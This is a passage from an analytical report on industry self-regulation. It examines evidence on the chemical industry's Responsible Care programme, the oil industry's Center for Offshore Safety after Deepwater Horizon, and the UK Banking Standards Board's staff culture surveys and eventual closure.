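Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* addressed the selection effect more directly, using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. It relied on instrumental variables, which here are facts that make a firm more likely to join but don't directly affect how much a particular plant pollutes. For a firm with several plants, these were the circumstances of its other plants. Suppose that local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, and if it joins, its plant in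 Louisiana becomes a member's plant, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Differences in membership that arise this way are closer to an experiment than those that arise because a dirty firm wants to deflect criticism.

Before correcting for selection, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that members' plants emitted about 20 per cent more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than otherwise similar plants. After the correction, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 per cent and was not statistically significant, so most of the original gap arose because dirtier firms were more likely to join.

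The published version of 2013 covers more plants (3,278) and estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year. In both versions, membership did not reduce pollution. They differ on whether membership increased it, so the 15.9 per cent estimate is less certain than its precision suggests.

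The working paper also reports that Responsible Care members' pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6 per cent for non-members. A defender of the programme could cite this difference, but members started with dirtier plants, and King and Lenox found that dirty plants tend to improve faster anyway.

A more serious objection is that the method assumes cleaning up one of a firm's plants does not make it easier to clean up the others. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger checked this assumption statistically and found no sign that it was wrong. But if the programme did change corporate culture, the change would presumably spread between plants through head office, as might any other change prompted by pressure on one plant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also predicted a firm's current membership from its membership the year before, a doubtful choice because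 whatever unmeasured trait led the firm to join probably still affects its pollution.

### Members' accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. They counted 304 accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, each of which killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They looked separately at 212 of these that involved leaks, high pressure, fires or explosions, or that led investigators to cite a breach of safety rules related to the programme's codes.

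In the raw data, members' plants had more accidents than non-members'. To correct for selection, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a firm's emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants, which the law was forcing firms to cut. A firm that has to cut these pollutants anyway can meet the programme's pollution code at little extra cost, so it has more reason to join for the good publicity. They argue that this share should not affect accidents directly, since equipment that cleans exhaust air does not stop a worker falling or pressure building up in a tank.

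The table gives accidents per 100 plants a year. The last two columns are the model's estimates for members' plants, first without the programme and then with it.

| | Non-members, actual | Members, actual | Members without programme | Members with programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 1.12 | 1.59 | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Process or code-related accidents | 0.74 | 1.19 | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

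On these estimates, membership reduced accidents by 69 per cent, or about three per 100 plants each year, and reduced process and code-related accidents by a larger percentage. The effect on fatal accidents was not statistically significant.

The table also shows why the size of the effect is doubtful. The model predicts that, without the programme, members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members' plants actually had, which would make the members a very dangerous set of firms. The second row is even harder to accept. It counts only some of the accidents in the first row, so its rate can't be higher, yet the model predicts 6.70 process and code-related accidents without the programme and 4.31 accidents of every kind. The two figures come from separate estimates, which are both imprecise and statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level.

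The published version also reports a simpler method, which matches members' plants with non-members' plants that have similar recorded characteristics. With this method, the estimated reduction is 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Members had 1.59, which implies that they would have had about 2.25 without the programme and that it cut accidents by more than a quarter. This estimate is easier to believe, although matching can't correct for unrecorded differences. Responsible Care probably reduced accidents, but how much is uncertain.

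### Why accidents might fall when pollution does not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the split by the costs and benefits to the firm. An accident damages the firm's own plant, costing an average of $26m in the studies they cite, and raises its liability and insurance costs. Preventing accidents can be cheap, because it depends heavily on senior managers' attention, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Cutting pollution, by contrast, often means buying new equipment, and much of the harm from pollution falls on people outside the firm. The law also left several of the reported pollutants unregulated, so a firm might gain nothing by cutting them.

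This fits the earlier six-firm example, in which firms acting in their joint interest ignored losses that fell on the public. It is still a conjecture, because neither of the two economists' studies measured what safety or pollution control cost individual plants. Researchers could test it by checking whether members made deeper cuts in the pollutants that were costing them money.

Rivals may also care more about each other's accidents than about each other's routine emissions. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one firm's accident harmed other chemical firms more after a major industry crisis, and less after Responsible Care began. If chief executives expected to suffer for a competitor's explosion, they had good reason to press that competitor at the regional meetings. But King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect its members by changing how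 the public sees the industry, whether or not the plants get any cleaner. The harm may have shrunk after Responsible Care began simply because investors became readier to believe that an accident was one company's fault.

King and Lenox note that members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms did, and so looked dirtier than they were. Careful reporting could account for members' high recorded pollution, but it would affect accident figures less, because deaths are hard to leave out of the records. It does not by itself explain why members improved more slowly, unless their reporting kept getting more thorough.

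The difference between the pollution and accident findings may be smaller than it looks, because the two sets of studies correct for selection differently and the largest accident estimates are the least believable.

### Who joins, and the power to expel

King and Lenox also examined which firms had joined by 1990. Members tended to be larger, more specialised in chemicals and better known. The researchers measured how well known a firm was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. Members also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry, and they polluted more than other firms of the same size and branch.

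Large specialised firms such as Dow and DuPont had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they gained from improving it even if others contributed nothing. Dirty firms instead had reason to join because membership would help them argue, after an accident or a lawsuit, that they had followed accepted practice and had not been negligent. Economists use the term "adverse selection" for cases where a scheme attracts the participants who will harm it most.

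An association's power to expel members could change which firms join. Suppose membership is worth $3m a year to any firm, and following the codes costs a clean firm $1m and a dirty one $5m. If nobody checks, the dirty firm joins, ignores the codes and gains $3m. If the association reliably expels firms that ignore the codes, the dirty firm would have to spend $5m to gain $3m, so it stays out. Outsiders can then treat membership as a sign that a firm is cleaner, which makes membership worth more to clean firms.

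Lenox and Nash looked for this pattern in a 2003 study of more than 4,000 American firms and four trade-association programmes in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. As Lenox summarises the results, more polluting firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms tended to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who did not comply. Lenox calls the link to expulsion speculation, and that caution is justified because the programmes were in different industries and differed in many other ways, any of which might explain who joined.

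But the dirty firm in the example stays out and goes on polluting. INPO largely avoided this problem because a utility that left would probably have lost its insurance, whereas a chemical company could leave its association and stay in business. As Nash notes, a firm can also benefit from a trade association's lobbying without belonging to it.

Competition law stops members from punishing firms that never join, so only a public backstop can readily force the code on them. Lenox considers whether governments should relax that law or reward firms that take part. *Policing pollution*, the Australian Institute of Criminology's study of the Australian programme, argues that voluntary compliance by most firms may depend on forcing the code on the minority who free ride.

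### Outside certification

By 2002 government rules covered 75 per cent of the American programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988, according to Vidovic and colleagues, and some companies were distancing themselves from the programme. The association replaced the codes with a management system and announced that independent auditors would certify it. When Lenox presented further research that year, the association replied that it had already dropped the old codes. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with a direct role in improving the programme.

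Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. Accredited firms audit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. It can choose a version of the certification that also meets ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard, to avoid a second audit. Members must also publish environmental data. In Finland, by contrast, about a hundred companies a year take part voluntarily and report data about themselves, according to the Chemical Industry Federation of Finland's *Responsible Care*.

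In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared how accidents changed at members' plants and other plants after the 2005 change. They found that certification had no statistically significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were. The result held when they accounted for firms' choice to join.

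Vidovic and colleagues made a similar comparison for air emissions in their 2013 draft. Emissions fell at both members' and non-members' plants, and certification did not significantly speed up the fall among members. The accident study is firmer evidence because these results were preliminary. The economists reworked them for *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), which covers 821 plants.

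The timing of the reform may hide some of its effect. The 2013 draft treats members as certified from 2005, although some had until the end of 2007 to finish their audits. Firms had known since 2002 that they would be audited, and any improvements they made in advance would count as pre-certification performance. Serious accidents are also rare, so even a study of more than a thousand plants could miss a modest improvement.

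Another possible reason certification changed little is that a company can pass the audit without meeting any particular limit on its emissions. Auditors confirm that the company has procedures for setting goals and measuring progress, but the company chooses the goals, as it did under the old codes.

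## The Center for Offshore Safety

Responsible Care belonged to a trade association that also lobbied for its members. In March 2011 the American oil industry set up its new safety body, the Center for Offshore Safety, inside the same kind of association. A presidential commission had told the industry not to do this two months earlier.

The commission was investigating the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 20 April 2010, when oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and an explosion and fire on the drilling rig killed 11 people. The National Academies, private institutions that advise the United States on science, estimate that 3.19 million barrels of oil escaped and that BP had to pay at least $30bn.

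The Oil Spill Commission blamed BP and its two main contractors: Transocean, which ran the rig, and Halliburton, which cemented the well. It also thought the whole industry had a weak safety culture. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate of offshore workers per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

A few weeks before the blowout, Transocean had commissioned a survey of its crews' views on safety. The reviewers found the Deepwater Horizon "relatively strong" in many respects, but 46 per cent of the crew members surveyed thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

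### Why the commission ruled out the trade association

The commission recommended a safety institute modeled on INPO to supplement stricter government regulation. The institute's own staff and experts on loan from the companies would audit each member's safety culture. Members would report their audit scores to their boards and insurers and make their contractors follow the same standards. The commission's staff also wanted the institute to hand out rewards and sanctions, according to Insurance Journal (2010). Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US* reports that William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, suggested that the institute could "discipline or eject" companies that failed to adopt the best practices.

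The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, was the obvious host. API had written many of the industry's technical standards, and the federal government had adopted a number of them as regulations. The commission acknowledged API's expertise but objected that it was also the industry's principal lobbyist and regularly resisted safety rules that would raise costs.

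One such rule concerned safety and environmental management systems, which are a company's written arrangements for finding hazards, controlling changes to equipment and procedures, maintaining machinery and investigating accidents. The regulator first considered requiring them in 1991. Most companies that responded asked it to wait while the industry developed a voluntary approach, and API published a recommended practice, RP 75, in 1993. The National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*, a 2016 study, reports that enthusiasm then faded. The number of companies in the regulator's voluntary safety survey fell from 70 in 1998 to 17 in 2009.

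API and another industry group continued to oppose a binding rule. They sent comments to the regulator in September 2009, seven months before the Macondo blowout, when a well off Australia had been blowing out for 25 days. They said that 14 of the 33 accidents the regulator had cited involved loss of well control, and that they could not see how the rule would have prevented them. The National Academies concluded that better risk assessment, procedures and project execution would have prevented most of them.

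The commission also objected that API worked by consensus. A standard that needs the agreement of nearly every member will tend to be one that nearly every member can already meet. An industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator".

API's cementing standard shows how much a slow process can matter. Cement seals the space around a well's steel lining, and it had been the biggest single problem in losses of well control. The regulator asked API for a standard in 2000. After repeated delays, API issued one in May 2010, the month after the Macondo blowout. The National Academies say the standard effectively addressed the faults at the root of both Macondo and the Australian blowout. The delays may have had ordinary technical causes, but a body concerned only with safety would have had more reason to hurry.

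The commission's last reason was public trust. It did not believe that the industry could persuade Americans it had changed while an advocacy organisation controlled its safety body.

### The industry's reply

*Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011) gave API's response on the day the commission's report came out. Erik Milito, an API director, said the commission had done "a great disservice" to the industry's workers by casting doubt on an entire industry because of a single incident. API said that the industry had already acted to improve safety and that API was developing a safety programme for deepwater operations, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

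Milito's complaint about a single incident was weak, because the commission had listed 79 accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which companies lost control of a well in the Gulf. It had also cited the gap in deaths between American and European waters. Milito's complaint also did not address API's conflict of interest.

The American Petroleum Institute (API) board approved the Center on 17 March 2011 and named INPO and a British offshore safety programme among the models for it. API's president, Jack Gerard, said in ISHN's *Petroleum industry to create Center for Offshore Safety* (2012) that the Center would rely on independent auditors. API's *Key Improvements to Offshore Safety* later called the Center's creation "a groundbreaking achievement" and said it gave the industry an important link to regulators.

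### Audits, certificates and shared data

The Center's most important job is deciding who may audit offshore companies. The federal government made management systems compulsory in October 2010, and a 2013 rule required an accredited outsider to lead audits of them. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the regulator created after the disaster, incorporated three of the Center's auditing documents into its rules. BSEE's *Information to Lessees (ITL) and Operators of Federal Oil and Gas Leases* (2015) recognised the Center as an accreditation body. The Center was still the only one in 2020, according to the SPE Gulf Coast Section (2020), a local branch of the petroleum engineers' society.

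An audit works as follows:

1. The Center sets the audit procedure and the auditors' qualifications, and accredits firms that meet them. By 2022 it had accredited five, according to World Oil (2022).
2. An operator, the company in charge of a well or platform, hires one of those firms to examine its management system.
3. The operator sends the audit report to BSEE, which holds it responsible for fixing any problems.
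4. An operator that wants a certificate from the Center must also resolve the findings through a corrective action plan.

Only the last step is optional. A company that does badly therefore has more to fear from BSEE than from the Center, which can withhold a voluntary certificate. This is much milder than the power Reilly had in mind, which was to discipline or expel members.

Under this arrangement, the government also relies again on documents written inside API, a practice the commission had criticised. A lenient standard for auditors could weaken every audit in the Gulf, although BSEE at least sees the reports.

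The National Academies' committee was not convinced that outside audits should be compulsory. It argued that a properly independent internal audit can do more good than an outside one, because the company's own people feel responsible for the result. It also agreed with an earlier study that a management system is only a means to a safety culture, which exists "where the work occurs". Responsible Care's disappointing results with outside certification give some support to the committee's doubts about outside audits.

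The Center also collects safety data from its members, shares lessons from incidents and publishes annual reports and guidance. The Center's *BSEE International & Domestic Standards Workshop* (2012) lists its early projects, which included getting senior leaders to engage with work sites and checking contractors' skills.

### Who joined and who stayed out

The first column of figures below comes from the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016), and the second comes from *Beyond Compliance*, the Academies' short version of that study.

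| | Companies active in the Gulf | Members of the Center, May 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | about 75 | 14 |
| Drilling contractors | 17 | 6 |
| Other contractors and suppliers | more than 1,000 | 10 |

Fewer than a fifth of operators belonged to the Center, but most of its members were major international producers, so it covered a much larger share of the industry's work. World Oil put that share at about 75 per cent of hours worked in 2022.

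At first the Center admitted only deepwater operators as full members. It opened membership to all companies in early 2015, but independent producers working in shallower water declined to join because of the cost. Having to undergo regular audits and share the results may have discouraged others.

Companies also had little to lose by staying out. They could comply fully with the federal rules without joining, and the Center's accredited auditors served every operator, according to Offshore's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates*. A non-member could get a recognised audit and benefit from any improvement in the industry's reputation without paying dues or giving the Center its accident data. Opening the auditors to everyone was sensible for public safety, but it removed a reason to join.

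The missing companies matter because small operators vary widely. According to the National Academies, some are excellent, while others train their workers less and choose contractors on price alone. Those that think they can't afford to invest in safety may also hide accidents.

The companies involved at Macondo were large. Transocean was the world's largest operator of offshore rigs, and nine of the 11 dead worked for it. Halliburton, one of the largest oil service companies, supplied cement that had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. A body of large companies could therefore cover many of those capable of causing another deepwater disaster, if it included their contractors. In 2016, 11 of the 17 drilling contractors were still not members of the Center.

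### Independence from API

The National Academies called the Center a "strong, positive step", but repeated the commission's advice that it should be independent of API. They also wanted membership to count towards a company's fitness to operate, for contractors as well as operators. They left open whether the regulator or the industry would enforce this.

As the commission pointed out, the oil beneath the outer continental shelf belongs to the American people, so the government can set the terms for drilling and could require companies to join a safety institute as one of those terms. API's role makes compulsory membership harder to justify, because the government would be forcing companies to join part of an organisation that lobbies it.

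The National Academies' case against API as host rests mainly on how the Center looks to outsiders. They say the connection "raises questions" about its objectivity but give no example of API weakening an audit. The independents stayed out mainly because of cost, so a separate Center with the same dues might not have attracted them. Having API as host probably harmed the Center's legitimacy with the public more than its standing with oil companies.

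The Center remains part of API, which still described it as its own in *Advancing Safety and Sustainability Offshore Through COS*, written in the Center's second decade. The Center has done more to address cost. A new pricing model encouraged companies such as Arena Offshore, EnVen and Apache to join, according to Hart Energy's *Safety First, Safety Always*, a promotional article. Any company working offshore can now seek a certificate, and, according to API's *The Center for Offshore Safety*, the scheme also covers offshore wind and operations outside American waters.

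Few companies have obtained certification from the Center. HWCG (2025), a consortium that responds to well blowouts, says the Center had issued only 45 certificates to 24 companies since 2013. HWCG was the first non-operator to receive one since 2019.

### What INPO had and the Center lacked

Offshore installations are far more numerous and varied than American reactors. In November 2015 the Gulf had more than 2,500 shallow-water platforms and 33 mobile drilling units, which move between wells with different geology and carry crews from several companies. Visiting every installation, the way INPO visits every nuclear plant, would be a huge job, but the number of platforms is a poor reason not to send INPO-style teams to the deepwater rigs. The commission noted that there were about as many exploratory rigs as nuclear sites, and it advised the institute to inspect the riskiest operations first.

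The lack of a common insurer was harder to overcome. American utilities depend on one mutual insurer, which expects them to belong to INPO. Offshore, a handful of major companies could cover a serious accident themselves and many small ones bought limited insurance, so no single insurer could make the whole industry join a safety body. The law generally capped an offshore company's liability for damages from a spill at $75m, on top of the clean-up costs, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken a regulation. Congress considered raising the cap to as much as $10bn after Macondo, but the effort stalled because smaller companies feared they couldn't afford the premiums.

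Oil companies also had more secrets to protect. Michael Bromwich, who then headed the offshore regulator, warned that they might resist inspections that revealed technical information to competitors. Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, told the commission that "Safety is not proprietary", though he too suggested that only some of INPO's methods would transfer. Companies also worried that working together on safety could lead to antitrust claims.

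Hiring commercial auditors partly solves the secrecy problem, because companies don't have to admit competitors' engineers. But companies then lose the exchange of working methods that peer review allows.

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, gave the National Academies five reasons for INPO's success, including its exclusive focus on nuclear safety and its independence from its members and the regulator. The oil industry could not make its rigs as uniform as reactors or create a common insurer quickly, but it could have given its safety body a single purpose by setting it up outside API.

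### Evidence of results

The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) concluded that offshore operations had become safer since 2010 but found "little evidence" that the industry was working together on safety culture, according to Safety+Health. The second finding is discouraging for the Center, because getting companies to work together was one of its main purposes.

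It is hard to say how much of the improvement in safety the Center caused, because the government created BSEE and made management systems compulsory in the same period. Comparing members with non-members would not isolate the Center's effect either, because members are mostly large companies that work in deeper water.

The underlying data are also poor. When the regulator tightened its reporting rules in 2006, recorded injuries, fires and crane incidents jumped, which suggests companies had been leaving many out. API and its allies opposed those rules, and persuaded the government to require reports of gas leaks only when they triggered a shutdown. Smaller leaks are an early sign of trouble, and Britain and Norway already collected data on them. Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, praises the Center's work on management systems but says it "has fallen short in gathering the data needed"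 to assess offshore safety.

Even accurate injury counts can mislead. In 2009 BP reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999. From 1992 to 2006, companies lost control of one deepwater well in 499, compared with one in 370 in shallower water, and none of the deepwater incidents killed anyone. A company watching only these figures would have had little reason to worry about Macondo. Full reporting of gas leaks and other near misses would give researchers more data and let them check whether members' rigs improve faster than similar rigs run by companies outside the Center.

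## The UK Banking Standards Board

After the 2008 financial crisis, the British Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards to investigate how bankers behaved. One of its members recalls in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* that many good people in banking "either felt unable or feared to question". The commission's 2013 report recommended a professional body for banking and left the industry to pursue the idea. The largest banks asked Sir Richard Lambert, a former head of the CBI, an employers' organisation, to design the body, and the Banking Standards Board (BSB) opened in April 2015.

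INPO and the Center for Offshore Safety dealt with culture as one part of preventing accidents, while the BSB worked mainly on culture. Its main tool was a staff survey. It hoped to prevent failures in banking such as misleading customers, rigging interest rates or keeping quiet about a risk.

Membership of the Banking Standards Board was voluntary and open to any bank or building society in Britain. Members' fees funded it, but bankers did not control the board. Ethical Systems' *The UK's Banking Standards Board* describes an early board of 14, split evenly between financial executives and outsiders. Over the years, the outsiders included a consumer advocate, a moral philosopher and a bishop.

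The BSB had no power to discipline anyone, which annoyed some politicians. At a House of Commons hearing recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), the MP John Mann read out a list of large fines on banks and asked what the point of the BSB was. He also said the committee had not really known it existed. Alison Cottrell, the BSB's chief executive, replied that managing culture was the job of each bank's board, and that a BSB with legal powers would be a completely different organisation.

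Mann also asked which was the largest firm that had chosen not to join. Dame Colette Bowe, the BSB's chairman, was not sure which was largest but said that J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs were not members. TSB, which had received about 100,000 complaints after moving its customers to a new computer system, was not a member either. Another MP asked why some firms had not joined, and Bowe suggested asking the firms themselves.

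### The yearly assessment

The BSB did not think there was one right culture for a bank. It chose nine characteristics that it expected any good culture to have: honesty, respect, openness, accountability, competence, reliability, responsiveness, resilience and shared purpose. The Financial Services Culture Board, as the BSB renamed itself in 2021, explains in the guide to its survey data how it measured them. The assessment ran as follows:

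1. Each firm listed its business areas and the number of people in each. Most firms then invited all their employees to take part, and a few large ones invited a random sample.
2. Employees had two or three weeks to answer an online survey, usually in spring. It gave them 36 statements to agree or disagree with on a five-point scale. Their answers went straight to the BSB, which collected no names.
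3. At firms that wanted more depth, the BSB's chairman wrote to the firm's chairman with questions about culture. Staff of the BSB interviewed executives and directors and ran focus groups with junior and middle-ranking employees.
4. The board of each firm received a private report and discussed it with the BSB. It showed which quarter of the participating firms the bank fell into on each question, without naming the others.
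5. The BSB published the combined results for all firms, usually the following spring.

In 2018, the Banking Standards Board held 89 focus groups with 837 employees and interviewed 71 executives and directors at nine firms.

Some of the 36 statements were favourable to the firm, such as "I believe senior leaders in my organisation mean what they say". Others were unfavourable, including one about seeing unethical behaviour rewarded. Mixing the two made it easier to spot people who gave every statement the same answer, and the BSB excluded responses from anyone who strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with all of them.

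It then turned the answers to each statement into a score from 0 to 100. Suppose 20 per cent of a bank's staff strongly agree that senior leaders mean what they say, 40 per cent somewhat agree, 20 per cent are neutral, 10 per cent somewhat disagree and 10 per cent strongly disagree. The five answers count for 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the bank scores 20 + 30 + 10 + 2.5, or 62.5. A bank where 62.5 per cent strongly agreed and everyone else strongly disagreed would get the same score, though its staff would be much more divided. The BSB reversed the scale for unfavourable statements.

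| Year | Employees asked (thousands) | Employees who replied (thousands) | Share who replied | Firms taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 82 | 28 | 34% | 22 |
| 2017 | 106 | 36 | 34% | 25 |
| 2018 | 188 | 72 | 38% | 26 |
| 2019 | 195 | 82 | 42% | 29 |
| 2020 | 182 | 73 | 40% | 31 |
| 2021 | 130 | 46 | 35% | 24 |
| 2022 | 122 | 42 | 34% | 23 |

### What the staff said

The Banking Standards Board (2018) reported that scores in its second survey had improved on 25 of the 36 questions since 2016 and fallen on none. Out-Law (2019), a law firm's news service, reported little change in 2018, and the Banking Standards Board described the two years before 2020 as a "sideways trend". Scores rose again in 2020, most of all on leadership, health and wellbeing, and how firms responded to employees' feedback.

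In 2017 about a quarter of bank employees surveyed said that working at their firm was bad for their health, and 44 per cent felt under excessive pressure. Bowe told the Treasury Committee that every board was shocked when it first saw such figures. Some directors pointed out that they already did many things to support their staff. Cottrell said that the areas with good scores did not stand out for their gym memberships or fruit bowls. Employees cared more about whether the firm treated people fairly.

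The BSB gave particular attention to "speaking up", by which it meant any employee's willingness to question a decision or point out a problem, not just formal whistleblowing. In the 2017 survey, 27 per cent of respondents said they would worry about the consequences for themselves if they raised a concern, according to Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2018). Only 49 per cent said people at their firm did not get defensive when colleagues challenged their views.

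People who are afraid to speak up may still do it, so in 2018 the BSB added questions about what people had done. It asked whether they had wanted to raise a concern in the past year and whether they had raised it. It then asked those who had spoken up whether anyone took them seriously, and those who had not what stopped them. *Speaking up* (2019), an article from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how banks treat customers, says that a quarter of employees with concerns had kept them to themselves.

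Cottrell told MPs that staff commonly kept quiet because they feared the consequences, distrusted promises of confidentiality, or believed nothing would be done. Staff found it easier to object when something would clearly hurt a customer or break a rule. They found it much harder when the problem was a colleague's bullying, or when managers had already approved a project and its deadline was close.

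The trade newsletter FIN reported that by 2022 firms had improved steadily on leadership, taking responsibility and speaking up, but that the customer scores were more disappointing. Since 2016, staff views of their leaders had improved much more than their views of what customers got. Just over half of employees said it was as easy to cancel one of their firm's products as to obtain it. This is the survey's most damaging finding, because the BSB defined a good culture as one that produces good results for customers and society.

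### How scores can rise without better conduct

A repeated survey is useful for showing a board which areas to investigate. If one division scores much lower on the same questions than the rest of the bank, or than similar divisions elsewhere, someone should find out why. An executive at one member firm said that when one area scored badly on honesty and responsiveness, the firm sent its human resources managers to ask what was wrong. An outside survey can also reveal things that an internal one misses. Cottrell said that employees sometimes gave the BSB different answers than they gave their own employer.

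Industry-wide trends are harder to trust, partly because the set of firms in the survey kept changing. The BSB weighted each firm's result by its number of employees. Suppose a bank with 60,000 employees scores 60 and another with 40,000 scores 70, which gives an industry score of 64. If the bigger bank drops out, the industry score rises to 70, even though nothing has changed at either bank. This was a real problem by 2022, when the survey covered over a third fewer employees than in 2019.

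The BSB also changed four of the 36 survey questions in 2017 and warned against comparing the answers to them with those from 2016. One question had asked whether employees often felt under "considerable" pressure, and from 2017 it asked about "excessive" pressure. Fewer people will agree with the new wording even if their workload stays the same, and the BSB counted a fall in agreement as an improvement. The changes can account for at most four of the 25 improvements it announced for 2017.

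Events outside the banks also affected the answers. The 2020 survey took place during the pandemic, when chief executives were talking directly to staff far more than usual. An insider thought lockdown had boosted the leadership scores but believed the improvement had started earlier.

In every year, most of the employees surveyed did not reply. The BSB included a firm in comparisons only if its margin of error was reasonably small (about seven percentage points for firms with 300 or more employees). But that margin accounts only for chance differences in who replies, not for bias from employees who don't reply because they doubt the survey is anonymous. Those employees may well be the ones most afraid to speak up.

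Even if the scores captured what employees believed, the BSB still had to show that banks with better scores treated customers better. Cottrell told MPs that this was an assumption. She said nobody had established a direct link between culture and results, and the BSB had decided to get on with the work instead of spending years looking for one. In 2021 the Financial Services Culture Board was working with the Bank of England to compare scores with outcomes. A year later Wainwright, its head of data science, still called the relationship "very difficult" to demonstrate. He thought that seven years of surveys had produced enough data to begin exploring it, but the organisation was due to close within months.

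### Privacy and its price

The BSB promised its members that it would never publish a league table. This probably made staff's survey answers more honest, because managers had less reason to coach them. It also let directors discuss bad results without a regulator present. Cottrell said some of the most difficult conversations were with firms that had expected to be in the top quarter and were not.

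But a private report puts little pressure on a board that doesn't care. A board could learn that its firm was in the bottom quarter and do nothing. The heads of American utilities learn each other's INPO grades, whereas a bank's directors learned only that some unnamed firms had done better. The BSB let each firm decide whether to disclose its results, so customers, investors and journalists learned about a particular bank only if it chose to tell them. Some firms shared the main findings with their staff.

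Confidentiality also makes it hard to tell whether the BSB changed anything. Outsiders can see the spread of scores across firms each year, but can't follow one bank to see whether it improved after a bad report. There is no comparison group either, because the BSB surveyed only firms that had volunteered. Those firms were probably more interested in culture than the ones that stayed away. Cottrell acknowledged this selection effect when she called them a "self-selecting group".

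*Understanding Best Practice in Industry Self-Regulation* (Beunza and Rahanjam, 2023) gives the fullest account of the BSB's influence. The 15 interviewees agreed that the survey had been the BSB's most effective tool and that its members had become much more aware of culture. Banks now had whole teams devoted to the subject. One interviewee thought that firms had changed little since 2017 on the questions about customers.

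These recollections are useful but weak evidence that the BSB succeeded. The BSB arranged the interviews, and some of the interviewees were its own employees and board members. Beunza had also trained BSB staff. He and Rahanjam call their conclusions "merely indicative".

Their study also mentions better evidence. The BSB helped one bank run an experiment on speaking up in its branches, in which some staff received an intervention and a control group did not. Anything that affected the whole bank, such as a new chief executive or a lockdown, would have affected both groups, so any difference between them would be much easier to attribute to the intervention. A second bank ran a randomised trial on psychological safety, meaning whether people feel able to take risks in front of colleagues. Beunza and Rahanjam do not report how large the effects were. Even a large effect would show only that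 the particular intervention worked, not that BSB membership did.

### Why it closed

The BSB opened its membership to all financial firms in 2021 and renamed itself the Financial Services Culture Board, but its survey still shrank. On 24 January 2023 the Financial Services Culture Board (2023) announced that it would close that year. It was still solvent, but its projects ran for many months and it was no longer confident that its income would last the year. Members provided that income, so this implies that too few of them could be relied on to keep paying, though the board did not explain why in its statement.

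The lists of firms in the survey show that the trouble started well before the announcement. Standard Chartered last took part in 2018, Barclays and Citi in 2019, NatWest and Santander UK in 2020, and Morgan Stanley in 2021. A bank could skip the survey and remain a member, so these dates don't prove that the banks had stopped paying. Still, the survey was the main benefit of membership, and by 2022 HSBC, Lloyds and Nationwide were the only very large firms left in it. Newcomers such as a car-finance company and a currency-exchange business could hardly replace the banks that had dropped out.

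Each departure also made the survey less useful to the firms that stayed. To protect anonymity, the BSB compared a business area across firms only if at least seven of them, later five, had reliable results. It could compare eight investment banks in 2016 and five in 2020, but from 2021 there were too few. In 2022 there were also too few firms to compare in commercial banking. A bank deciding whether to renew was therefore offered less than it had joined for.

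Regulation may have played a role, but the evidence is mixed. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives personally responsible for their part of a bank, could have made a voluntary body seem unnecessary. But the regime began in 2016, when the BSB was a year old, and participation kept growing until 2020. The regime also gave banks a reason to use the BSB, because they knew what the rules required but not how to do it. A member told Beunza and Rahanjam that the discussions of the regime were the most valuable of all the BSB's roundtables.

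The FCA's later Consumer Duty is a more plausible cause. It requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and was about to take effect when the BSB closed. Similar rules did hurt another voluntary body, the Lending Standards Board, which oversaw how banks treated borrowers. City AM's *Santander UK to quit lending standards body over risk of regulatory confusion* reports that when Santander UK gave notice that it was leaving, it argued that the Consumer Duty and new rules on refunding fraud victims would replace the voluntary standards. The Lending Standards Board closed after the biggest banks had left, according to The Intermediary's *Lending Standards Board to close, removing independent lending protection for SMEs*. Santander's letter was about leaving the Lending Standards Board and does not explain why the bank had stopped taking the BSB's survey several years earlier.

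The BSB may also have made itself less necessary. It let anyone use its guidance on good practice, and its members had learned to run their own culture surveys and hired their own behavioural scientists. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the order of events better than one based on the accountability rules.

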